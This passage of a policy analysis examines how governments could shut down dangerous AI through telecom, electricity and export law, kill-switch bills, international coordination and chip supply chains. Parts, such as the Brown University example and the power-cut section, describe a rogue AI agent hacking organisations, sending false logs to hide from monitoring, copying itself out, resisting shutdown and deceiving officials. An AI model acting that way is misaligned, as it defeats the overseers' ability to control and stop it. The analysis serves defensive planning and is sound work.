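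No President has tried to use section 706 on the internet, so no court has settled whether it applies. If it does, it reaches further than a licence would, because it covers "any facility" for wire communication, whoever owns it. The President could then close a private backbone such as the one Microsoft built between its AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, but it would be hard to argue that the AI chips at either end are a communications facility.

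### Broadband after the Sixth Circuit ruling

Companies that sell broadband over cable or fibre do not need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, so the FCC cannot revoke one.

The FCC nearly gained the power to revoke a broadband provider's permit on security grounds. Under the Communications Act, a "telecommunications service" carries customers' messages unchanged, as a phone line does, and its provider is a common carrier that needs the FCC's permission to operate. An "information service" lets people store, retrieve or process information, and the FCC has much less power over it. The FCC has switched broadband between the two categories several times. In 2024 it classified broadband as a telecommunications service, mainly so that it could require providers to treat all traffic equally (net neutrality). This would also have given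 every broadband provider an automatic permit, which the FCC could then have withdrawn from a particular company.

On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 rules. It held that broadband is an information service under the Act, so the FCC cannot regulate its providers as common carriers. The rules had never taken effect, because the court had suspended them.

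The ruling removed the most obvious way for the FCC to create a broadband licence under existing law, so Congress would now probably have to create one. The ruling did not deal with emergencies, and it leaves the dispute over section 706 open because that section depends on the broader term "wire communication".

Mobile companies need spectrum licences, which the FCC can revoke, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to contest the decision. The threat of losing a licence might persuade a mobile company to obey an order, but it would have little effect on a data centre connected by fibre.

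### Permits for undersea cables and international carriers

Some American permits do cover private long-distance networks. A 1921 law requires a licence to operate a submarine cable between the United States and another country. The FCC issues these licences, and the government can revoke one to promote national security. Google, Meta and other large technology companies need them for their own cables.

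The government has used this power. Google and Facebook helped pay for a cable from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, and had laid most of it when security officials objected to the Hong Kong connection in 2020. The companies gave up that part and applied to use only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines.

International carriers need another permit, under section 214 of the Communications Act. In October 2021 the FCC revoked the permit of China Telecom's American subsidiary because it feared that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. Security agencies had recommended the revocation 18 months earlier. The company had 60 days to stop the services that the permit covered, but in 2024 it was still running cloud services and exchanging internet traffic in the United States, because neither required the permit.

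The case suggests that revoking permits would be a slow and limited way to halt AI. The process took a year and a half, even against a company with little political support in Washington, and it didn't affect the data-centre business. A President could demand that the FCC move faster in an emergency, but the permits would still cover only connections abroad. Revoking them might hinder an AI from copying itself to another continent, but it wouldn't affect traffic between two data centres inside the United States.

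### Europe, Britain and China

In the early 2000s, the European Union replaced most individual telecom licences with a general authorisation, a standing permission for anyone who follows the rules, to encourage competition. A new provider may have to notify the national regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval. Providers still need individual permission to use radio spectrum.

A regulator can bar a company that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules. If a breach creates an immediate and serious threat to public safety, the regulator can impose urgent measures for up to three months before it finishes its investigation. But an ISP doesn't break any rule by carrying traffic for a dangerous AI, so a government would have to use its own emergency laws, which differ from country to country, and its courts might object. In 2024 France blocked TikTok during riots in its Pacific territory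 of New Caledonia. Nearly a year later, France's highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful, partly because the government had set no time limit on it.

Britain also abolished individual licences, in the Communications Act 2003, but gave ministers a stronger power instead. Under section 132, a minister who reasonably believes it necessary for public safety or national security can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The wording isn't limited to public networks, so it might cover a cloud company's private fibre.

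The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the government broader powers, which probably cover data centres as well as networks. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security, the government can make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, including regulations to take over private property. These lapse within a week of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. No government has yet used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

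In China, the state owns the three main carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. Cloud companies generally lease their long-distance lines from these carriers, so an order to the three could cut most private backbones too. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict communications in a particular region, with the central government's approval, to deal with a serious threat to public order. In 2009, before that law existed, the authorities responded to riots in Xinjiang, a region of about 20 million people, by cutting off most of its internet access for about ten months.

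China also requires a licence to rent out data-centre space or cloud computing, which its telecom rules treat as telecom services. Companies such as Alibaba must get this licence from the industry ministry. A company that uses a data centre only for its own work may not need one, though ignoring an order from the ministry would still be risky.

| | Licence to sell fixed-line internet service | Licence for a company's own fibre on land | Telecom licence for a data centre | Main emergency power over networks |
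| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No federal licence | No | No | Section 706, if it covers the internet |
| European Union | No; notification at most | Usually no | No | National laws |
| United Kingdom | No; general conditions apply | Usually no | No | The 2003 and 2004 Acts |
| China | Yes | Companies mostly lease from state carriers | Yes, if it serves other companies | Cybersecurity Law, plus state ownership |

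Licensing power is therefore weakest in the country with the most AI compute and strongest in the country with the second most. The third premise, that governments can make operators cut the internet, is doubtful for the United States if "can" means "have clear legal power to".

The President's power to order a disconnection may be less doubtful in practice than in law. If the President asked the ten largest American network companies to disconnect something during an obvious catastrophe, most would probably agree without waiting for a full legal review. Courts can also be slow. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills without a statute that allowed it, and the Supreme Court did not rule against him until nearly eight weeks later. An unlawful shutdown of AI might last as long if companies obeyed the order until a court ruled.

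### Ordering the data centre instead

A government powerful enough to make an ISP disconnect a data centre could instead order the data centre's operator to switch off the machines. That order would be more precise, would stop training as well as public use, and would leave hospitals and banks online. It would also work on an air-gapped system, which cutting the network would not stop.

A government usually doesn't need to order a large AI data centre's internet connection cut in order to stop its computing. These data centres are enormous buildings with known owners, and police can enter them if the owners refuse to cooperate. Cutting the connection has an advantage only if the government doesn't know which machines to stop, or if the operator has lost control of them and nobody can get to the site quickly.

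No American law explicitly allows an official to order a private data centre to stop computing because its AI is dangerous. When the government wanted to stop people from using two AI models in 2026, it had to use a law meant for something else.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the government feared that people could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not tell which users were American, so everyone lost access until 1 July.

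The legal basis was export control. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. The rule makes sense for an engineer's access to secret chip designs, but it fits a chatbot less well because the user gets answers and never receives the model. The Commerce Department had earlier advised companies that letting customers use software over the internet, without giving them a copy, was generally not an export.

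*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises what Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote about the order for the legal publication Lawfare. He thinks the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it.

The order is the best evidence so far that a government can stop the use of a model without interfering with the internet. One letter to one company had a worldwide effect. Mondaq's article points out that even running the model in a British data centre would not protect British customers, since the developer could still connect to it and turn the service off.

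But the order depended on Anthropic obeying it and still controlling its models. It would have achieved nothing against a developer that had lost control, or against copies on other people's machines. Export law is also a poor basis for a complete halt. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using both models, and so could the company's American staff internally. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 similarly wouldn't directly stop a British company from using British technology.

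Using the power also gave other countries a reason to escape it. A British MP complained that hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost access, and politicians across Europe called for the continent to develop its own models faster (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. One critic called the package "very feeble", and Europe may not reach that capacity. If it does, an American order will stop a smaller share of the world's AI.

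### The Brown University ladder

In a Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues set out six steps for cases in which a developer could not or would not stop its own AI. The steps run from detecting the problem to cutting the electricity, ordered from most precise to bluntest, and each of them can fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
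| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or passwords nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut the network connection | Backbone companies, exchange points, owner of the building | Too many companies to reach, and weak legal powers |
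| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or copies of the AI abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking, and runs it as an agent on rented machines in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner rents space to many companies. The model's developer has no control over this copy. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new accounts for itself. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

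In a case like this, the government might try step 5. According to the paper, this probably wouldn't work, because officials would have to reach many private companies to close every path out of the building. The paper also describes the legal powers for doing so as ill-suited, untested, or both. The uncertainty over section 706 is one example. The building's owner could in principle unplug every cable where it enters, but an owner willing to do that could turn off the machines at step 4.

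A capable AI might also cause several steps to fail at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. The paper warns against treating a failure of all the earlier steps as an unlikely coincidence, because a hostile system would be trying to cause it.

### Cutting the electricity

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports the Brown paper's finding that American law offers essentially no way to cut power to AI computers quickly. Electricity law wasn't written for a customer whose computers might harm people thousands of miles away.

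The main federal emergency power over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and grids to connect during a shortage. It would be difficult to use against a rogue AI, because a rogue AI isn't a shortage and the section is about supplying power, not withholding it. Some states have rules for disconnecting large customers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires big new customers to install equipment for cutting their supply remotely when the grid is close to collapse. Similar equipment could disconnect a rogue AI's data centre, but officials would need a different legal reason to use it.

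Colgan and colleagues think a government would realistically have to go to court. A judge could order the operator to shut down, or eventually order the utility to disconnect it. Heatmap News adds that the delay might give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere.

Even an immediate cut would not stop the chips immediately, because many data centres store enough generator fuel for a day or two. At 100 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds to copy, so in 48 hours the AI could send out

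48 × 3,600 ÷ 80 = 2,160 copies,

if it had somewhere to put them. Cutting the network at the same time would prevent this, but then the success of the power cut would depend on step 5. Police could also stop fuel deliveries and wait. That would work well against a training run or an AI confined to the building, and badly against one that could still get out. A growing number of AI data centres also have their own gas turbines, and for those a cut to the grid connection might make little difference.

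The paper's claims cover only a moderately dangerous AI on machines that people can identify. According to the paper, people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a threat to civilisation. That seems right, and it applies to network shutdowns too. The law would matter most in the early or ambiguous stages of an emergency, when officials would still worry about being sued and the AI would be easiest to stop.

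### The bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a clearer power at steps 2 and 3. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to be able to block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities, or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these after an incident, if the order was proportionate to the danger. The company would carry out the order, since the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers.

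Incidents that would allow such an order include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage would also count.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. The maximum fine is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a system that just meets the threshold. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would make more than that each day, and might decide to delay complying for a few days.

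On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise the bill will lapse, and a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The AI Emergency Button Act, a simpler bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate has not voted on the bill.

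A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill has had less attention as a kill switch but may matter more for training, because the Kill Switch Act deals mainly with systems already on sale.

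Supporters argue that the breaches of 2026 served as a warning and did little harm. Congressman Ted Lieu writes that OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's got online because an outside supplier had left a path open. A company with a tested shutdown procedure would presumably respond faster to either kind of accident than one that had to improvise.

Paul objected that Kennedy's requirement is too open-ended. He asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection applies much less to the House bill, because its cost and revenue thresholds would exclude nearly all medical software.

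The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attacks the House bill more broadly. It starts with a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown tool that runs on those servers would then be useless. If the switch did work, a hacker who gained control of it could turn off a model that hospitals or air-traffic controllers had come to rely on. Companies could reduce this danger by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, though that would also make it slower.

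Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which would make companies build the means in advance and let officials inspect them. But the Act would probably not cover the paper's own example, because the hacking firm would fall below the revenue threshold and the original developer wouldn't be operating the copy.

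President Trump may veto whatever Congress passes. Giella reports that before the midterm elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and they lost both chambers. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so supporters would need many Republican votes. Giella writes that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might cooperate.

### California's proposal

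California may act sooner. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revisited the idea, giving officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not require anyone to install a kill switch.

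A report described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* proposes that California should be able to order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they could shut them down, and would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days.

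According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the proposed order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court afterwards. This would avoid the delay that worries the Brown researchers. To limit abuse, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order when the danger passed.

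California's AI safety bills are not yet law. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, and that on 23 November he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers were due back on 7 December.

Many of the chips that run Californian companies' models are in other states, but California could still give its order to the people who control the models at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. The Frontier Act could limit California's power to do this. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting, although one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

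## How many governments would have to act together

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, so a few governments could close most of the known AI data centres. Nearly every government would have to shut down its networks to contain an AI that had already spread, because the AI could survive in any country that stayed connected. Either way, rivals would have to trust each other in an emergency. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but the agreement doesn't commit either side to shutting anything down.

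### Where the chips are

The newest estimates of where AI chips have gone come from Epoch AI, which uses customs records and domestic production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's chips are less powerful on average, so its share by number of chips is higher, at 18% according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same research.

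The American share of new computing power is growing. Banyan Hill puts it at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. Recent deliveries matter most because total capacity is growing so fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power), growing by a factor of 3.3 each year. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up 1 − 1/3.3, or about 70%, of the total.

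Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent most of it from these companies and a few others. The American companies also have data centres abroad, so an order from Washington could affect computing outside the United States. A host government might object, but the company could probably stop the machines remotely before that government could intervene.

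The figures show each country's share better than they show which buildings hold the chips. A separate Epoch AI database lists the locations of large AI data centres, but it covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The ownership estimates also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, roughly 2% to 9% of Stanford's world total.

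*Globalna AI računalna središta*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, reports that Oxford researchers found 33 countries with data centres able to train or run AI, and 24 with the kind of computing needed to train advanced models. The analysis concerns cloud computing, so counting military and university machines could add more countries.

### Reaching 90%

The United States and Chinese governments would have been enough to cover about 90% of known AI computing, on Epoch AI's older figures. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of large GPU clusters and China had 15%. But the data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's clusters, according to the website *US vs China*, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

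On the newer figures, the two countries have 82% between them, so other governments would have to supply another 8 percentage points. One more government would be enough if it had 8% by itself. If the next countries had 2% each, four more would have to join, and if they had 1% each, eight more. In total, between three and ten governments would therefore have to act together. The number would be at the lower end if China has many smuggled chips that the import figures miss, or if the US government could close American-owned sites abroad.

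Covering 90% may not be enough, though. The other 10% of Stanford's total is 1.7 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times the estimated capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which may be large enough to train a frontier model. To leave less than Fairwater's capacity uncovered, governments would have to cover more than 97% of the total. The remaining chips would be scattered among many owners, who would find it hard to combine them for one training run but could easily keep running existing models.

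### Why a network shutdown needs more governments

Each data centre that a government closes reduces AI computing, even if other governments don't act. If a country with 1% of the world's chips refuses to close its data centres and all the others close theirs, only 1% of the computing continues.

By contrast, a network shutdown against a spreading AI could fail if even one country stayed out. Suppose that country had 0.1% of the world's AI computing power. That is about 17,000 H100 equivalents, enough for more than 900 servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and every server could hold a trillion-parameter model. Copies of the AI in that country could keep running and communicating, and could spread again when the other countries reconnected. Since a single server is enough to run a copy, even a country that isn't on the Oxford list could host one.

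The number of governments that would have to act depends heavily on when the shutdown happens. If every copy of the AI is still in one country, that country's government could contain it by cutting the country's internet links abroad. Once copies have crossed the border, every country that might have one would have to act, and in the first days nobody would know which countries had copies.

| Measure | Governments needed | If one small country refuses |
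| --- | --- | --- |
| Close known AI data centres | Three to ten for 90% of computing power | Its own small share continues |
| Isolate an AI that is still in one country | One | No effect |
| Shut down networks against an AI that has spread | Every country that may have a copy | Copies survive there and may return |

A country could also disconnect only itself from the internet to keep the AI out. That might work for a while, but the country would have to stay disconnected for as long as the AI survived anywhere else.

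### Getting to a joint shutdown

Governments would first have to agree that the danger was real. One AI company and its victims would probably hold most of the evidence at first. OpenAI did not notice its part in the Hugging Face breach until six days after the breach ended, although both companies are American. The Chinese government would have had to trust the American government's account of what had happened, or ask for logs that might reveal American security flaws. If the Americans then asked it to turn off its networks, it might reasonably suspect a trick.

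Governments that did agree would have to act at nearly the same time. Even Iran, with its single main gateway, needed more than two hours to cut itself off from the internet in January 2026. If one country finished an hour after the others, an AI there could use that hour to send dozens of copies of itself abroad over one fast link. Noon in Washington is the middle of the night in Beijing, so the officials who could give the order there might be asleep.

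The harm at home would differ between countries. Iran kept its banks and shops going for months on a domestic network, and China could probably do something similar. The United States has no such network, so cutting the internet would do more damage there. Closing data centres instead would spare hospitals and banks, but American companies would bear most of the loss, while China could get a much larger rival to stop by giving up far less computing power.

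Each government would want proof that the others had complied. Monitoring companies can see a country's public internet traffic collapse within minutes, as they did in Afghanistan. They have to measure traffic because a country's network routes can stay visible after the traffic stops, as Iran's did. They cannot see military networks that are not connected to the public internet. Heat cameras on satellites could probably show whether a huge data centre was running, but not whether a few servers were running in a basement.

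Governments would also have to keep talking after the internet went down, to report copies that had escaped and to decide when to reconnect. They could use dedicated phone lines and satellite links. The United States and China have had a direct line between their defence ministries since 2008, but either side can refuse to talk. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

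### When it pays to stay connected

A country that stayed online while its rivals were offline would take customers from their banks and cloud companies. Its AI developers could keep working, and its armed forces would have better communications than everyone else's. This gives each government a reason to let the others shut down first.

A simple model shows how large the danger must be before that reason stops mattering. Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to shut down their networks, and that:

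- shutting down costs a state c
- a state that stays connected alone gains g, and the other state loses g
- each state loses D if the AI gets out of control
- the chance of this is p if neither shuts down, q if only one does, and zero if both do.

If a state expects its rival to shut down, it will lose c by joining in. Staying connected would give it g − qD on average. It should therefore join if

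qD > c + g.

If it expects its rival to stay connected, shutting down alone would leave it with −c − g − qD, and staying connected would leave it with −pD. It should shut down only if

(p − q)D > c + g.

That second condition is almost impossible to meet once an AI has spread. Copies would survive in the connected country, so q would be nearly as high as p, and the left side would be close to zero.

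Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shutdown costs 2% of a year's national income, staying connected while the other country shuts down gains 3%, and losing control of the AI costs 100%. If both governments put the chance of losing control below 2%, even a joint shutdown isn't worth the cost to them. Between 2% and 5%, both would be better off if they shut down together, but each would do better still by staying connected while the other shuts down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 5%, each government wants to shut down as long as it is confident that the other will too.

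A shared danger can make cooperation rational even between enemies, but each side has to believe that the danger is real and that the other will cooperate. Above 5%, the main obstacle is that neither government can be sure the other will shut down, though inspections and a reliable phone line could partly reassure them. Among other things, the model leaves out the other 190 or so countries and the chance that the two governments disagree about the danger. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 1%, the second will stay connected, and the first will gain nothing by shutting down.

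A halt to data centres has a lower c, because ordinary life goes on, but perhaps a higher g, because the state that keeps computing might pull ahead in AI. The usual argument against an American slowdown is that China would pull ahead in this way. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The article argues that China could not keep up without American help. If that is right, an American slowdown could slow China as well, and g is smaller than Sacks assumes.

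### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In the RAND crisis exercise on rogue AI agents, American participants' views of China changed completely depending on who they thought had attacked. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the US President's senior national security advisers, and a RAND facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

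Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, and the third had only one.

In the first half, the participants learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody told the participants who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after the government had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

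The participants considered several culprits before they knew who had carried out the attack. If China had done it, they thought it would be an act of war, and they wanted to move forces quickly to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw that these plans were incompatible, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

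A mistake in the first few days could therefore make a joint shutdown impossible. A capable AI might leave false evidence pointing to a rival state. The participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, neither of which requires another government's consent.

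Once they knew about the AI, all four groups said cooperation with China and other countries would be vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance, because one would be hard to create during the crisis. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of a weakened United States, the fear that g represents in the model. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecom equipment, so officials would need some other way to communicate.

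The exercise is useful evidence about how Americans with policy experience might reason, but weak evidence about whether a joint shutdown would happen. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the participants never found out whether it would accept their offers. The facilitator also gave them a definite answer about the culprit after one week, when a real government might still be arguing about it.

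### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

A government that can't get a rival to close a data centre could attack the site. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

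Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones, each with its own data centres, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two zones. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem had outages. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

Force can stop the computing in a particular building without the owner's cooperation or an agreement between governments. But customers with copies of their data elsewhere could start again before Amazon had made any repairs, and an escaped AI with copies of itself elsewhere could do the same. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iranian drones. The largest AI data centres are in the American interior, where an attacker would face much stronger defences and the risk of war with a nuclear power.

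### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states use the threat of such attacks to restrain each other. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

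*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to stop it from building such an AI. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the sites. If every state knew this, the paper argues, none would risk a rapid attempt to build superintelligence alone. The paper suggests building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing in advance on how far each kind of response would go.

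In the model, the threat of sabotage lowers g, because a state that keeps computing alone may lose its data centres. The threat could therefore help enforce an agreement as well as replace one, and it requires only one willing government.

The main doubt is whether a state could tell when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but to outsiders a training run that is about to produce superintelligence might look like any other, and the decisive advance might be a better method that uses no extra chips. The state would therefore risk either acting too late or starting a war over a false alarm. Supporters can reply that large AI projects employ thousands of people and leak constantly, so a rival's spies would probably learn enough to judge when to act.

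Critics at RAND, including Michael Mazarr, have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons and whether sabotage would work for long. A state that expected attacks could bury its data centres or spread its training over many sites, and Google's experiments with decoupled training suggest that a run could survive the loss of several sites. China would also have to hit about seven times as much computing power as the United States would to destroy the same fraction of its rival's capacity.

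The threat is also aimed at a state that is still developing an AI. It would do little against an AI that had already escaped, because the AI's location would be unknown and some copies would probably be in the attacker's own country.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to build the kind of channel the RAND participants wanted. After a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government published nearly the same text but called the talks an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

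Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, gave more detail at a meeting in November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected the two to compare how they test advanced models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

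Before the US government can warn China about an AI incident, it has to learn of the incident itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. California's current 15-day deadline for such reports would be far too long if an AI were copying itself.

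Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement would have no effect on a civilian AI that escaped from a company.

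Other events that month pointed towards rivalry. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He would presumably oppose an international order to close data centres, at least until he was convinced of the danger.

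Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. Even a limited channel for warnings could help with the first part of a joint halt, because a government that has received accurate warnings about small incidents is more likely to believe a warning about a large one. To go further, the two governments would have to decide in advance which data centres or networks each would shut down after a warning, and how each could check that the other had done so.

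## Stopping the production and sale of new AI chips

Governments could stop most production of new AI chips far more easily than they could shut down the internet. One company in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells, and three companies make almost all the specialized memory that AI chips need. All these companies are in countries friendly to the United States. China has a separate industry that could continue on its own, but in 2026 its leading AI chip company, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The harder problems would be persuading governments to give up a very profitable industry and keeping the same factories open to make chips for phones and laptops.

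### From a design to a server rack

Nvidia designs its chips with specialised software and pays other companies to manufacture them. AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei work in much the same way. New companies can enter chip design more easily than most of the later stages, though designing a chip still takes years. Intel put hundreds of engineers on its Pentium 4 processor for five years, according to *Slowing Moore’s Law*, an older essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

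A chip factory, or fab, prints the design onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The supplement estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030.

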